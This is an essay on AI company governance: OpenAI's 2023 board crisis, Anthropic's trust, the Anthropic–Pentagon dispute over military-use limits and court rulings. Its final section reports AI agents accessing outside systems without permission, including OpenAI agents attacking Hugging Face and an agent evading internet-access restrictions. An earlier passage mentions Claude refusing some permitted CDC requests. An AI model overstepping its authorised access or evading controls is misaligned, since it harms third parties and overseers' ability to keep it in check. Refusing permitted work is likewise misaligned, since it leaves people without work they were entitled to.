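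| Sunday 19 | Refused, and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch | Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team |
| Monday 20 | Remained in office | About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned |
| Wednesday 22 | Agreed to reinstate Altman, with every director except D'Angelo stepping down | Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings, as OpenAI announced a week later |

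These events are well established, but the reasons for the dismissal are not. The board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fried and Reiter think worries about safety played at least some part. They cite reports that Altman had clashed with Toner over a paper of hers that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

Shear, however, wrote within days that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board and attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, on the day it announced Altman's return to the board.

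The former directors have since given more detail. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He said much of the evidence had come from Murati.

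These accounts can be reconciled, because directors who don't trust what the chief executive tells them about safety can't oversee it, even if no particular product worries them. But Toner and Sutskever were defending their own decision, and Altman's supporters deny that he misled the board, so it remains unclear how serious the problem was.

During the crisis, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. That answer was defensible under nonprofit law, but it is unlikely to have reassured employees whose savings were in OpenAI's shares.

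### Staff with shares to sell

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were waiting to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital. During the crisis, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, outside investors were withdrawing from such deals and considering whether to value the shares at zero. The sale closed in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, compared with $29 billion a year earlier. Ignoring dilution, stock worth $1 million at the old price was worth almost $2.8 million at the new one.

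The chapter argues that superstakeholders are more dangerous to a mission than ordinary shareholders. Start-ups have little cash and banks rarely lend to them, so they pay scarce researchers in shares. An employee with only a salary usually wants her employer to be cautious, because she could lose her job if it failed. A leading AI researcher with shares has less reason for caution, because she can easily find another job and may gain a fortune if a gamble succeeds. Unlike most shareholders, she can also cripple the company by walking out with her colleagues.

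Microsoft had similar leverage as both an investor and OpenAI's supplier of computing power. Altman had told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. Microsoft also answered to its own shareholders, and its share price fell when the news broke.

All this explains how the staff and Microsoft could win, but it is weaker evidence about why the staff wanted to. Carrying out their threat would have made their OpenAI shares nearly worthless, so they stood to profit mainly if the board gave in. Microsoft reduced what they would lose by offering to match their pay. Sutskever and Murati also signed the letter, although by Sutskever's account both had helped to build the case against Altman. They presumably wanted to save the company, whatever they thought of him. The chapter concedes that it "can only speculate" about what happened.

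The board also made its position worse. It gave the staff almost no explanation, lost the support of its interim chief executive within two days and left Microsoft no time to prepare. The crisis is good evidence that employees can defeat a board that surprises them. It is weaker evidence that they can defeat a board that first publishes evidence of a specific danger, since some of the 700 might then have taken its side.

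Fried and Reiter count the episode as double trouble, because the directors nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors, and then Altman returned and most of the directors left. Sutskever and Murati were among the safety-minded staff who later left to found competitors. But three months after the episode, the investors owned shares in an $80 billion company, so the board endangered them without doing them much lasting harm. The damage to the mission is also uncertain, since researchers who leave can keep working on safety elsewhere. The case supports the opposite prediction at least as well, because people with no legal control defeated directors who had full legal control.

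*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers tying the shares a company gives its staff to safety. An engineer due 10,000 shares after three years might receive 12,000 if the company met its safety goals, but only 5,000 if it had a serious accident. The chapter points out that safety is hard to measure, that a danger may emerge long after the three years, and that a board that had drifted from its mission could manipulate the goals. It suggests having an outside body, such as Anthropic's trust, judge the results. Even if that body were honest, staff who would lose shares over an accident would have a reason to hide one.

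The company could instead pay its staff in cash borrowed on special terms. Under one proposal, it would not have to repay the debt if it met its social goals. Under another, low-interest debt would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting everyone else's holdings. According to the chapter, such debt is unlikely to attract enough investors. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars would probably find far too few.

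### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of a social mission

Fried and Reiter's main example of a mission body that did too much comes from Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company with progressive politics. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an 11-member board on which it would fill only two seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors and had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

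For two decades, Unilever and the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's kept their disagreements private. In 2008, for example, the Ben & Jerry's chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that the closure would devastate the local economy and, by their account, Unilever backed down.

The open conflict began in July 2021, when the independent directors decided to end sales in the territories that Israel has occupied since 1967. Ben & Jerry's told its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law prevented him from selling in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, also promised that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the independent directors publicly disowned that promise.

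At least six American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Unilever faced lawsuits in both countries. Its market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short period, but it had also published disappointing results around the same time. New York's pension fund held $111 million of Unilever shares, or less than 0.1% of the company, so the states' sales probably explain little of the fall.

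In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the occupied territories, including the Hebrew and Arabic brand names. The independent directors had wanted to end his sales in the territories, but lost any power to do so.

The directors sued, and in the settlement Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. Fried and Reiter treat this as money the directors extracted for favoured recipients, but on the directors' own view of the mission it was a partial success. The directors sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of breaking these promises, which Unilever denied.

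Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, at the end of 2025. Magnum limited the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's to nine years, which forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In January 2026, only the parent company's two appointees were left on the board. The former directors went to court to challenge the changes.

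Fried and Reiter show little sympathy for the directors, and Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. They argue that the Israel decision fell outside the company's historical mission, which covered matters such as sustainable farming and support for nonprofits. But the company's articles also referred to eliminating injustice in "international communities", so the directors had a reasonable case.

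The same uncertainty could arise at an AI company whose purpose is "the long-term benefit of humanity," which is even broader than social justice. Trustees who pick their own successors might eventually use that purpose to justify a cause the founders never imagined. The people who joined the Ben & Jerry's board in 2000 gave no sign that their successors would fight Unilever over Israel.

In other respects, Ben & Jerry's is a poor guide to AI companies. Its independent directors had little control over the business, so Unilever could transfer the Israeli part of it without them. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, appoints every director of the company and can stop a release. An AI company's mission also concerns the dangers of its own product, so its mission body has less reason to take up causes unrelated to the business.

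Doing too little could also cause far more harm at an AI company than at an ice cream company. Suppose a mission body has an even chance of costing investors $100 billion through a needless intervention, and a 1% chance of preventing a disaster that would do $5 trillion of harm. The expected loss and the expected benefit are both $50 billion, so society would break even. A mission body at an AI company could therefore be wrong much more often than it was right and still be worth having. Fried and Reiter recognise that AI, unlike ice cream, could threaten humanity, and they say they don't know whether it is good for society that investors can't remove OpenAI's guardians.

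Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have had mission bodies for about 35 years combined, with two public breakdowns. These show that breakdowns happen, but the sample is far too small to estimate how often.

### DeepMind's negotiations with Google

The founders of Ben & Jerry's got their independent board as part of the sale, whereas DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, tried to renegotiate its independence after Google bought it in 2014. Neither Google nor DeepMind published the proposals, so the best accounts of the negotiations come from journalists who spoke to people involved.

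When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, they secured a promise of an ethics board, but Google never revealed its members. According to a 2021 report in the Wall Street Journal, the founders then spent years seeking a separate legal structure for DeepMind. One idea was a structure used by nonprofits, reasoning that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021. The Journal also reported that a Google council made up mostly of the company's own executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

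Google had strong reasons to refuse to give up control of DeepMind. It owned all of the laboratory, which lost £477 million in 2019, and had written off £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed. It would have been paying for research it could not direct. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

DeepMind's researchers were as hard to replace as OpenAI's and could have threatened to leave, but there is no public sign that they did so as a group. The founders' bargaining power was probably greatest just before they sold the company, when Google still wanted something from them. By 2021 the founders were asking their only shareholder to give up control and offering nothing in return.

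### What the failsafe protects

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic may have avoided a similar crisis because of its failsafe, which originally let a supermajority of stockholders override the trust. They expect the failsafe to work mostly as a deterrent. Trustees who know investors can remove them will avoid unreasonable decisions. Investors will hesitate to remove trustees who are protecting the public from a real danger, partly because they fear public criticism or government intervention.

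This assumes that investors can recognise a real danger. Suppose the trustees block ten profitable releases, six of them dangerous and four harmless. If investors could tell which were which, they would override the trustees only on the four harmless ones, and everyone would gain. If they could not tell and overrode half of the decisions at random, they would on average allow two harmless releases and three dangerous ones. A trust is most valuable when its trustees see a danger that investors don't, which is also when investors are most likely to think them unreasonable.

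The failsafe that protects investors therefore also weakens the trust. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this and say it makes trustees more likely to do too little. The effect may be impossible to observe, because trustees who fear removal can stay quiet.

How much the original failsafe weakened the trust depended on a threshold that Anthropic did not announce. If it had been 85% of the shares, holders of just over 15% could have blocked its use. The seven founders together owned about 13% early in 2026, so they would have needed support from holders of only about 2% more. A high threshold would have made the founders the trust's main protectors.

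Arrangements besides the failsafe also limited the trust. Before the listing, the trust elected four of the seven directors (57%), one of whom was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder. Some decisions could require either 61% of the directors or the agreement of a director elected by certain investors, so the trust's four directors could not always decide alone.

Of the five original trustees, who included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, only Neil "Buddy" Shah was still serving in October 2026. Under the 2023 design, trustees serve one-year terms. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research suggesting that foundation-owned firms do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as virtual owners, and expresses doubt that people with one-year terms will come to feel that way. Short terms may also discourage trustees from disagreeing with their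 colleagues, who decide whether they stay.

### Pressure that founder votes leave in place

Fried and Reiter expected a public listing to dilute Anthropic's founders and make it harder for them to protect the trust from other investors. Anthropic instead gave the founders a fixed majority of general votes. Thezvi reads the filing to mean that outside investors can no longer threaten the trustees, but that the founders can if employees join them.

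The trust's formal power has also helped the founders. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. If the November press account of the seventh board seat is correct, the committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, whose holder would break a tie between the trust and the founders.

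Founder votes protect the company from hostile bidders and impatient public investors. According to KSL, once most of the founders have gone and their special share has expired, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms. Even someone who bought most of the ordinary shares would then need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors elected by shareholders.

But Anthropic still needs money. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes the company's warning that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The page also puts the company's cloud liabilities at $750 billion, about nine times what it raised in the share offering. A long delay would make those bills harder to pay, no matter who held the votes.

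Staff also remain powerful. In 2023, OpenAI employees had to wait for the company to arrange a sale of their shares. Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so once its employees are free to sell, they will depend less on a single deal. They will also see within minutes how much a dispute between the trust and the founders has cost them.

The founders also have money at stake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has about 245 million shares, according to a list Financial Express took from the prospectus. They are worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. A safety decision that cut the share price by a tenth would cost him $2 billion, or about $400 million if he had already given away the 80% he has pledged. He might well accept that loss. The greater risk may be that he and the other founders sincerely believe the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead, and so underestimate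 the danger of their own models.

The seven founders could in principle correct one another, but they have stayed united since leaving OpenAI in 2020, as The Straits Times observes. Their loyalty is useful against a hostile investor, but less so when one of them needs to tell the others to stop. Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder and has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, has no vote in the founders' company, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

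Founder votes also don't remove the pressure of competition. In February 2026, when shareholders could not have forced the change, Anthropic gave up its practice of pausing work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one at least as capable. Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition.

### Evidence that would settle the question

In the short run, the two predictions are closer than they appear. Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's guardians will provoke another crisis soon. The current directors presumably got their seats because people expected them to behave differently from the old board, and holding back OpenAI would protect the public less now that competitors have caught up. Researchers could also take an abandoned project elsewhere. Fried and Reiter expect the danger of overreach to grow later, as successors nobody can yet identify take over.

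The strongest evidence that a mission body can hold out would be for Anthropic's trust to remove a director over safety and for the decision to last. The director would have to stay off the board for a year or two, most of the staff remain, and the founders leave the trust's powers unchanged. At OpenAI, a comparable test would be for the safety committee to stop a release that managers wanted and a competitor was ready to match, since a halt that managers had already decided on would prove very little.

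The prediction that mission bodies do too little would look much stronger if the founders overruled the trust during a dispute about a model, or if trustees resigned and said that managers had ignored their warnings. Blocking a release that independent testers later found harmless would be evidence of overreach, as would a fight over a political cause unrelated to AI. One such mistake would not be enough reason to reject the design, given how much a single correct decision could be worth.

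A long period without conflict would be hard to interpret. Ben & Jerry's had twenty quiet years, during which its directors may have saved a factory without the public knowing. Silence from Anthropic's trustees could mean that managers take their advice or that the trustees have stopped giving any. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by publishing, perhaps after a year's delay, how often the trustees advised against a release and what the managers then did.

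## Who should decide on military use?

A government that wants an AI company's product for its army may not accept that the company's trustees, founders or investors should decide how the army uses it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose. The government then tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and all military contractors.

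Many people think elected governments should decide on military use. Voters can remove a president, and legislatures and courts can restrain one, but the public has no vote on a chief executive. A government also knows far more about a war than its suppliers do, and an army could hardly plan an operation if any supplier could withdraw its product halfway through. Elon Musk's refusal to extend Starlink to Sevastopol is the kind of decision that people with this view want governments to make instead of companies.

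Others think companies should be free to refuse work they judge wrong, because a developer may know better than the buyer where its product fails, and the government can still buy from somebody else. The effect of a refusal therefore depends on the competition. If only one company has a good enough model, its refusal is in effect a veto, but if four do, the army goes without only if all four refuse.

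Another view is that neither companies nor officials should decide alone. A legislature would set limits in public, and the armed forces would choose how to fight within them. Officials could not waive the limits, and companies could not add their own. The drawback is delay. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

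The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which draws on both sides' emails and sworn statements. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

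Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

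Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy some location records from data brokers without a warrant. Analysts could never study everybody's records by hand, but a model might use them to profile millions of people.

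At a meeting on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as too dangerous to use and the other as too important to do without. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, and the government took four measures within a week:

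| Measure | What it did | What the courts decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donald Trump's post, 27 February | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for some to phase them out | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Designation under section 3252, 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems | Unlawful (California, August) |
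| Designation under section 4713, 3 March | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | Lawful, by two votes to one (Washington, September) |

### Two courts and two statutes

Congress wrote section 3252 to deal with an "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that the statute was aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

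Section 4713 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design whenever it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives are irrelevant. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report on myMotherLode, adds that the judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute.

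The two rulings are compatible, but under the September one almost any supplier could present a risk, because every software company designs its product to do some things and not others. The main protection left is that the defence secretary must find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that no milder measure would do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest that it had different threats in mind.

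On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are too few to support a confident forecast.

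For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it, and in September it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Other agencies may still use them. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. Part of the department was therefore apparently adopting one Anthropic model while the rest was removing another.

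### The best case for each side

The government's legal case was that it could not trust Anthropic, but its best argument is that Claude may be unreliable. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and nobody accused it of malice. But a similar refusal during a battle could get people killed, and testers cannot try every request a soldier might make.

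Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, also said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call the company in real time for permission to exceed its limits. An army has good reason to reject such an arrangement, even if it agrees with the limits. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop anything, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

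Hegseth argued on democratic grounds that the president and the American people should decide what their armed forces do, rather than "unelected tech executives". This is persuasive about individual military operations, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It is less persuasive as a defence of the contract clause, because the rule that suppliers must accept all lawful uses came from Hegseth's own memorandum rather than from Congress.

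The Pentagon also writes some of the rules that define lawful use, so a promise to use Claude lawfully is partly a promise to follow rules that the department can change. For example, its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force but does not ban such weapons.

Anthropic could point out that the same two limits had applied throughout its work for the military, during which the Pentagon had praised Claude and given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic could not alter a model or switch it off once the military had installed it, and the Pentagon tested each new version before installing it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. On 4 March, the day after the formal designations, Michael emailed him that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

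On this evidence, the grounds for fearing sabotage look weak. The need for a dependable product is a good reason to choose another supplier, and perhaps to keep Claude out of systems that contractors build for the military. It does not justify barring a company that makes soldiers' boots from using Claude in its accounts department.

Anthropic's refusal did not keep Claude out of war either. The Pentagon was still using it in March to support the bombing of Iran, according to the Washington Post, as quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The company objected to two uses, and most military uses of AI fall outside them.

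### Did Anthropic's trust or legal form matter?

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic could legally give up revenue to avoid harming outsiders. It told the court that removing the limits would erode its founding purpose. But an ordinary board could also have refused to remove them, on the grounds that a lethal mistake by an unreliable model would ruin the company. The legal arguments that succeeded in California were about free speech, fair procedure and the limits of a statute, and they would protect an ordinary company equally well.

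In describing the negotiations, Lin names Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy but gives no role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust may have helped indirectly, because investors could not easily replace a board that was putting so much revenue at risk.

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be at least twenty times the contract's annual value. A board that cared only about profit could have accepted losing the contract, but would probably have given in once Hegseth made his threat. The refusal is therefore fair evidence that Anthropic's leaders cared about something besides immediate profit. It is weaker evidence that the company's legal form mattered, since the same leaders might have refused at an ordinary company they controlled.

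### Google and Project Maven

Google decided in 2018 to stop work on a military project, even though it had no governing body charged with protecting its mission. The Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage, and Google supplied image recognition software. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

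A week later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. The company promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

The episode suggests that employees with shares do not always push a company towards profit. Google's staff owned shares too, but managers told them the contract was worth only $9 million, far too little to affect the share price. Internal emails that reached the press suggested the work could eventually bring in $250 million a year. Even that was small for Google, so employees could follow their consciences while losing almost no money.

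Palantir, which specialises in software for governments, took over much of the work, and its Maven system later used Claude. In *The Role of "Everyone Else" in the International Effort Toward Responsible AI*, Conn (2025) warns that civilian developers will not prevent military use of their technology by staying away. She argues that armed forces are short of technical expertise and unusually cautious about new systems, so developers who want a say should work with them. Maven supports her warning. But Anthropic worked closely with the Pentagon, and its advice had little influence once the two sides disagreed about a contract.

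In February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance. It needed nobody's permission to do so. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Google's staff had also lost some of their power, and in 2024 the company dismissed about 50 people after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. In December 2025 Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform.

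### OpenAI's changing policy

OpenAI moved in the same direction while a nonprofit controlled it. In January 2024 it removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its models to develop or use weapons. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the defence company Anduril on protecting soldiers from drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

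OpenAI announced a deal for classified military work within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. It said the contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. After criticism, it added more explicit wording on surveillance. In a memo to his staff that the press obtained, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, having just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI.

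OpenAI's published contract wording helps explain why the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI after punishing Anthropic. The contract allowed all lawful purposes, and its limit on autonomous weapons applied where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The Pentagon could therefore loosen this limit by changing its policy, whereas Anthropic wanted a limit that would stay in place. However, OpenAI said it would run its models on its own cloud with its own safeguards, which could give it more practical control than Anthropic had over the copies of Claude on military systems.

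### Shareholder votes

Shareholders have occasionally voted on what technology companies sell to governments. In 2019 a proposal at Amazon would have stopped sales of facial recognition to government agencies unless the board concluded that the technology did not endanger civil rights. It won 2.4% of the votes, while a milder proposal for an independent study won 27.5%. Both mainly concerned the police and immigration authorities, but they raised the same worry about surveillance that Anthropic later had.

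Amazon's shares carry one vote each, and its founder, Jeff Bezos, held about 16% of them. If he opposed the study, roughly a third of the other votes supported it. Microsoft also has one vote per share but no controlling founder. In 2022, a shareholder proposal for it to report on the risks of developing products for the military fell well short of a majority. Ordinary investors evidently had no strong desire to restrict military work.

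At Alphabet it is harder to tell what investors want. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, whose supervoting shares give them 52.7% of the votes, could together defeat a proposal on military AI that every other shareholder supported. If they opposed a proposal that won 20% of all votes, it would have the support of about 42% of the votes they don't hold. The overall percentage therefore understates support among other investors.

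### How a state can overrule a company

A government's simplest tool is its purchasing power. It can choose its suppliers, set the contract terms and require contractors to impose them on subcontractors. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude. Purchasing power is enough when several companies compete for the work, but a government that wants a particular model from an unwilling developer needs the power to compel the developer to supply it.

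The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the main US law that lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. In 2020 Donald Trump used it to make General Motors produce ventilators. In 2023 Joe Biden used it to make AI developers report on their largest training runs, but Trump later revoked that executive order.

It is less clear that the Act could have removed Anthropic's limits. Federal rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. Making a company train a new model that no longer refuses certain tasks is also quite different from making it deliver an existing product sooner. Courts have not settled whether a usage policy counts as a term of sale or whether the Act can force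 a company to train a new model. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not given him the power.

A government can use export controls to stop a developer from supplying a foreign army, but not to make the developer supply its own country's army. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply.

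Security rules for contractors can change who runs a company, even when the government owns no shares in it. A company needs a clearance for classified work, and so do its most senior managers. If foreign owners control the company, the government may require them to hand their voting rights to American citizens it has approved. Those citizens then run the business largely independently of the owners.

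None of these powers depends on the company's legal form. OpenAI Group's directors would have to obey a valid order under the Defense Production Act even if the OpenAI Foundation objected. The limits on the government come from statutes and the Constitution, which is why Anthropic took its case to court.

### What a board can still settle

Corporate governance is mostly the wrong place for decisions about military use when they concern the conduct of a war. Directors don't see the intelligence, can't meet quickly enough and have no mandate from the people whose soldiers are fighting.

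The claim is much less convincing about what happens before a sale, when the developer decides how the model will behave. If a developer trains its public model to refuse questions about explosives, the model will also refuse a soldier unless the developer makes another version. Anthropic built special models for national security customers for this reason. Even a company that signs an "all lawful uses" clause has to choose which refusals to remove, and its board can decide who makes that choice and how they test the result.

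A board can also decide how reliable a model must be before the company sells it for a dangerous task. Suppose a model misidentifies one target in every thousand, or 50 in 50,000. If human checks caught 90% of those mistakes, five would remain. An army may reasonably accept that risk in one war and reject it in another, but it needs an accurate error rate, and the developer is often in the best position to provide it. The board can insist that customers receive this information even if the company loses a contract as a result.

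American law also leaves companies considerable choice about which friendly foreign armies to supply. Congress has no particular reason to protect the citizens of those countries from their own governments, so a board that asks how a foreign army treats civilians may be considering something that no American official has considered.

In the United States, Congress could write limits on the two disputed uses into law, which would take them out of contract negotiations. A company would no longer need to defend the limits alone, and the Pentagon could not avoid them by switching to a more compliant supplier. Until then, a board that wants limits should settle them before the military depends on the product. It can agree on a procedure for disputes that does not involve phone calls during an operation, and on a period in which the military can move to another supplier. It can also require more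 than one person's approval to waive a limit or end a contract.

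## Does legal form change what companies do, and who can enforce it?

Several leading AI developers discovered in 2026 that their models had accessed outside computer systems without permission, mostly during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body responsible for protecting the company's mission, while Google, Meta and xAI do not. If legal form changes what companies do, the two groups should have behaved differently.

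### Five developers in 2026

| | Who has control | Safety commitments | How the public learned of incidents | What it paused or held back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit appoints the directors of a PBC | Framework from 2023. Since 2025 OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | OpenAI announced the main one on 21 July, after the victim had reported an attack | Some training in the summer, more in September, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
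| Anthropic | A trust and seven founders share control of a PBC | Policy from 2023. Since February 2026 a pause depends on Anthropic's lead over competitors | Anthropic announced three on 30 July and a fourth in September | Outside cyber evaluations and some riskier training, for several weeks |
| Google | Two founders hold most of the votes in its parent company | Framework from 2024. Google dropped a separate pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025 | Google confirmed one after a press report | Wide access to Gemini 4 Argon at first |
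| Meta | One founder holds most of the votes | Framework from 2025 for stopping work on models with critical risks | Meta disclosed one by August | A Muse model |
| xAI | Elon Musk holds most of the votes in its parent company, SpaceX | Framework from August 2025, three months after xAI's own deadline | None publicly known | Nothing publicly known |

OpenAI's main incident was an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI announced it on 21 July, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That was only a day after the company concluded that its agents were probably responsible. But Hugging Face had reported the attack five days earlier, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long.

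Anthropic made its announcement, about tests going back to April, nine days after OpenAI's. The public learned of the earliest incident at least three months late, and the timing suggests that OpenAI's bad publicity prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* mentions that Meta had also disclosed unsanctioned actions by its systems by late August. Google did worst of the four because it confirmed its incident only after journalists had found out. But Meta came forward without a mission body, so the link between legal form and disclosure is imperfect.

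Counting incidents would be even less informative, because a company that looks hard for its own failures will seem more dangerous than one that doesn't. California says OpenAI told the state's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. Nobody outside Google or xAI knows what a similar search of their records would find.

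OpenAI took the most drastic precautions. It paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, it paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. But OpenAI had also had the worst known accident, which gave it good commercial reasons to be careful for a while.

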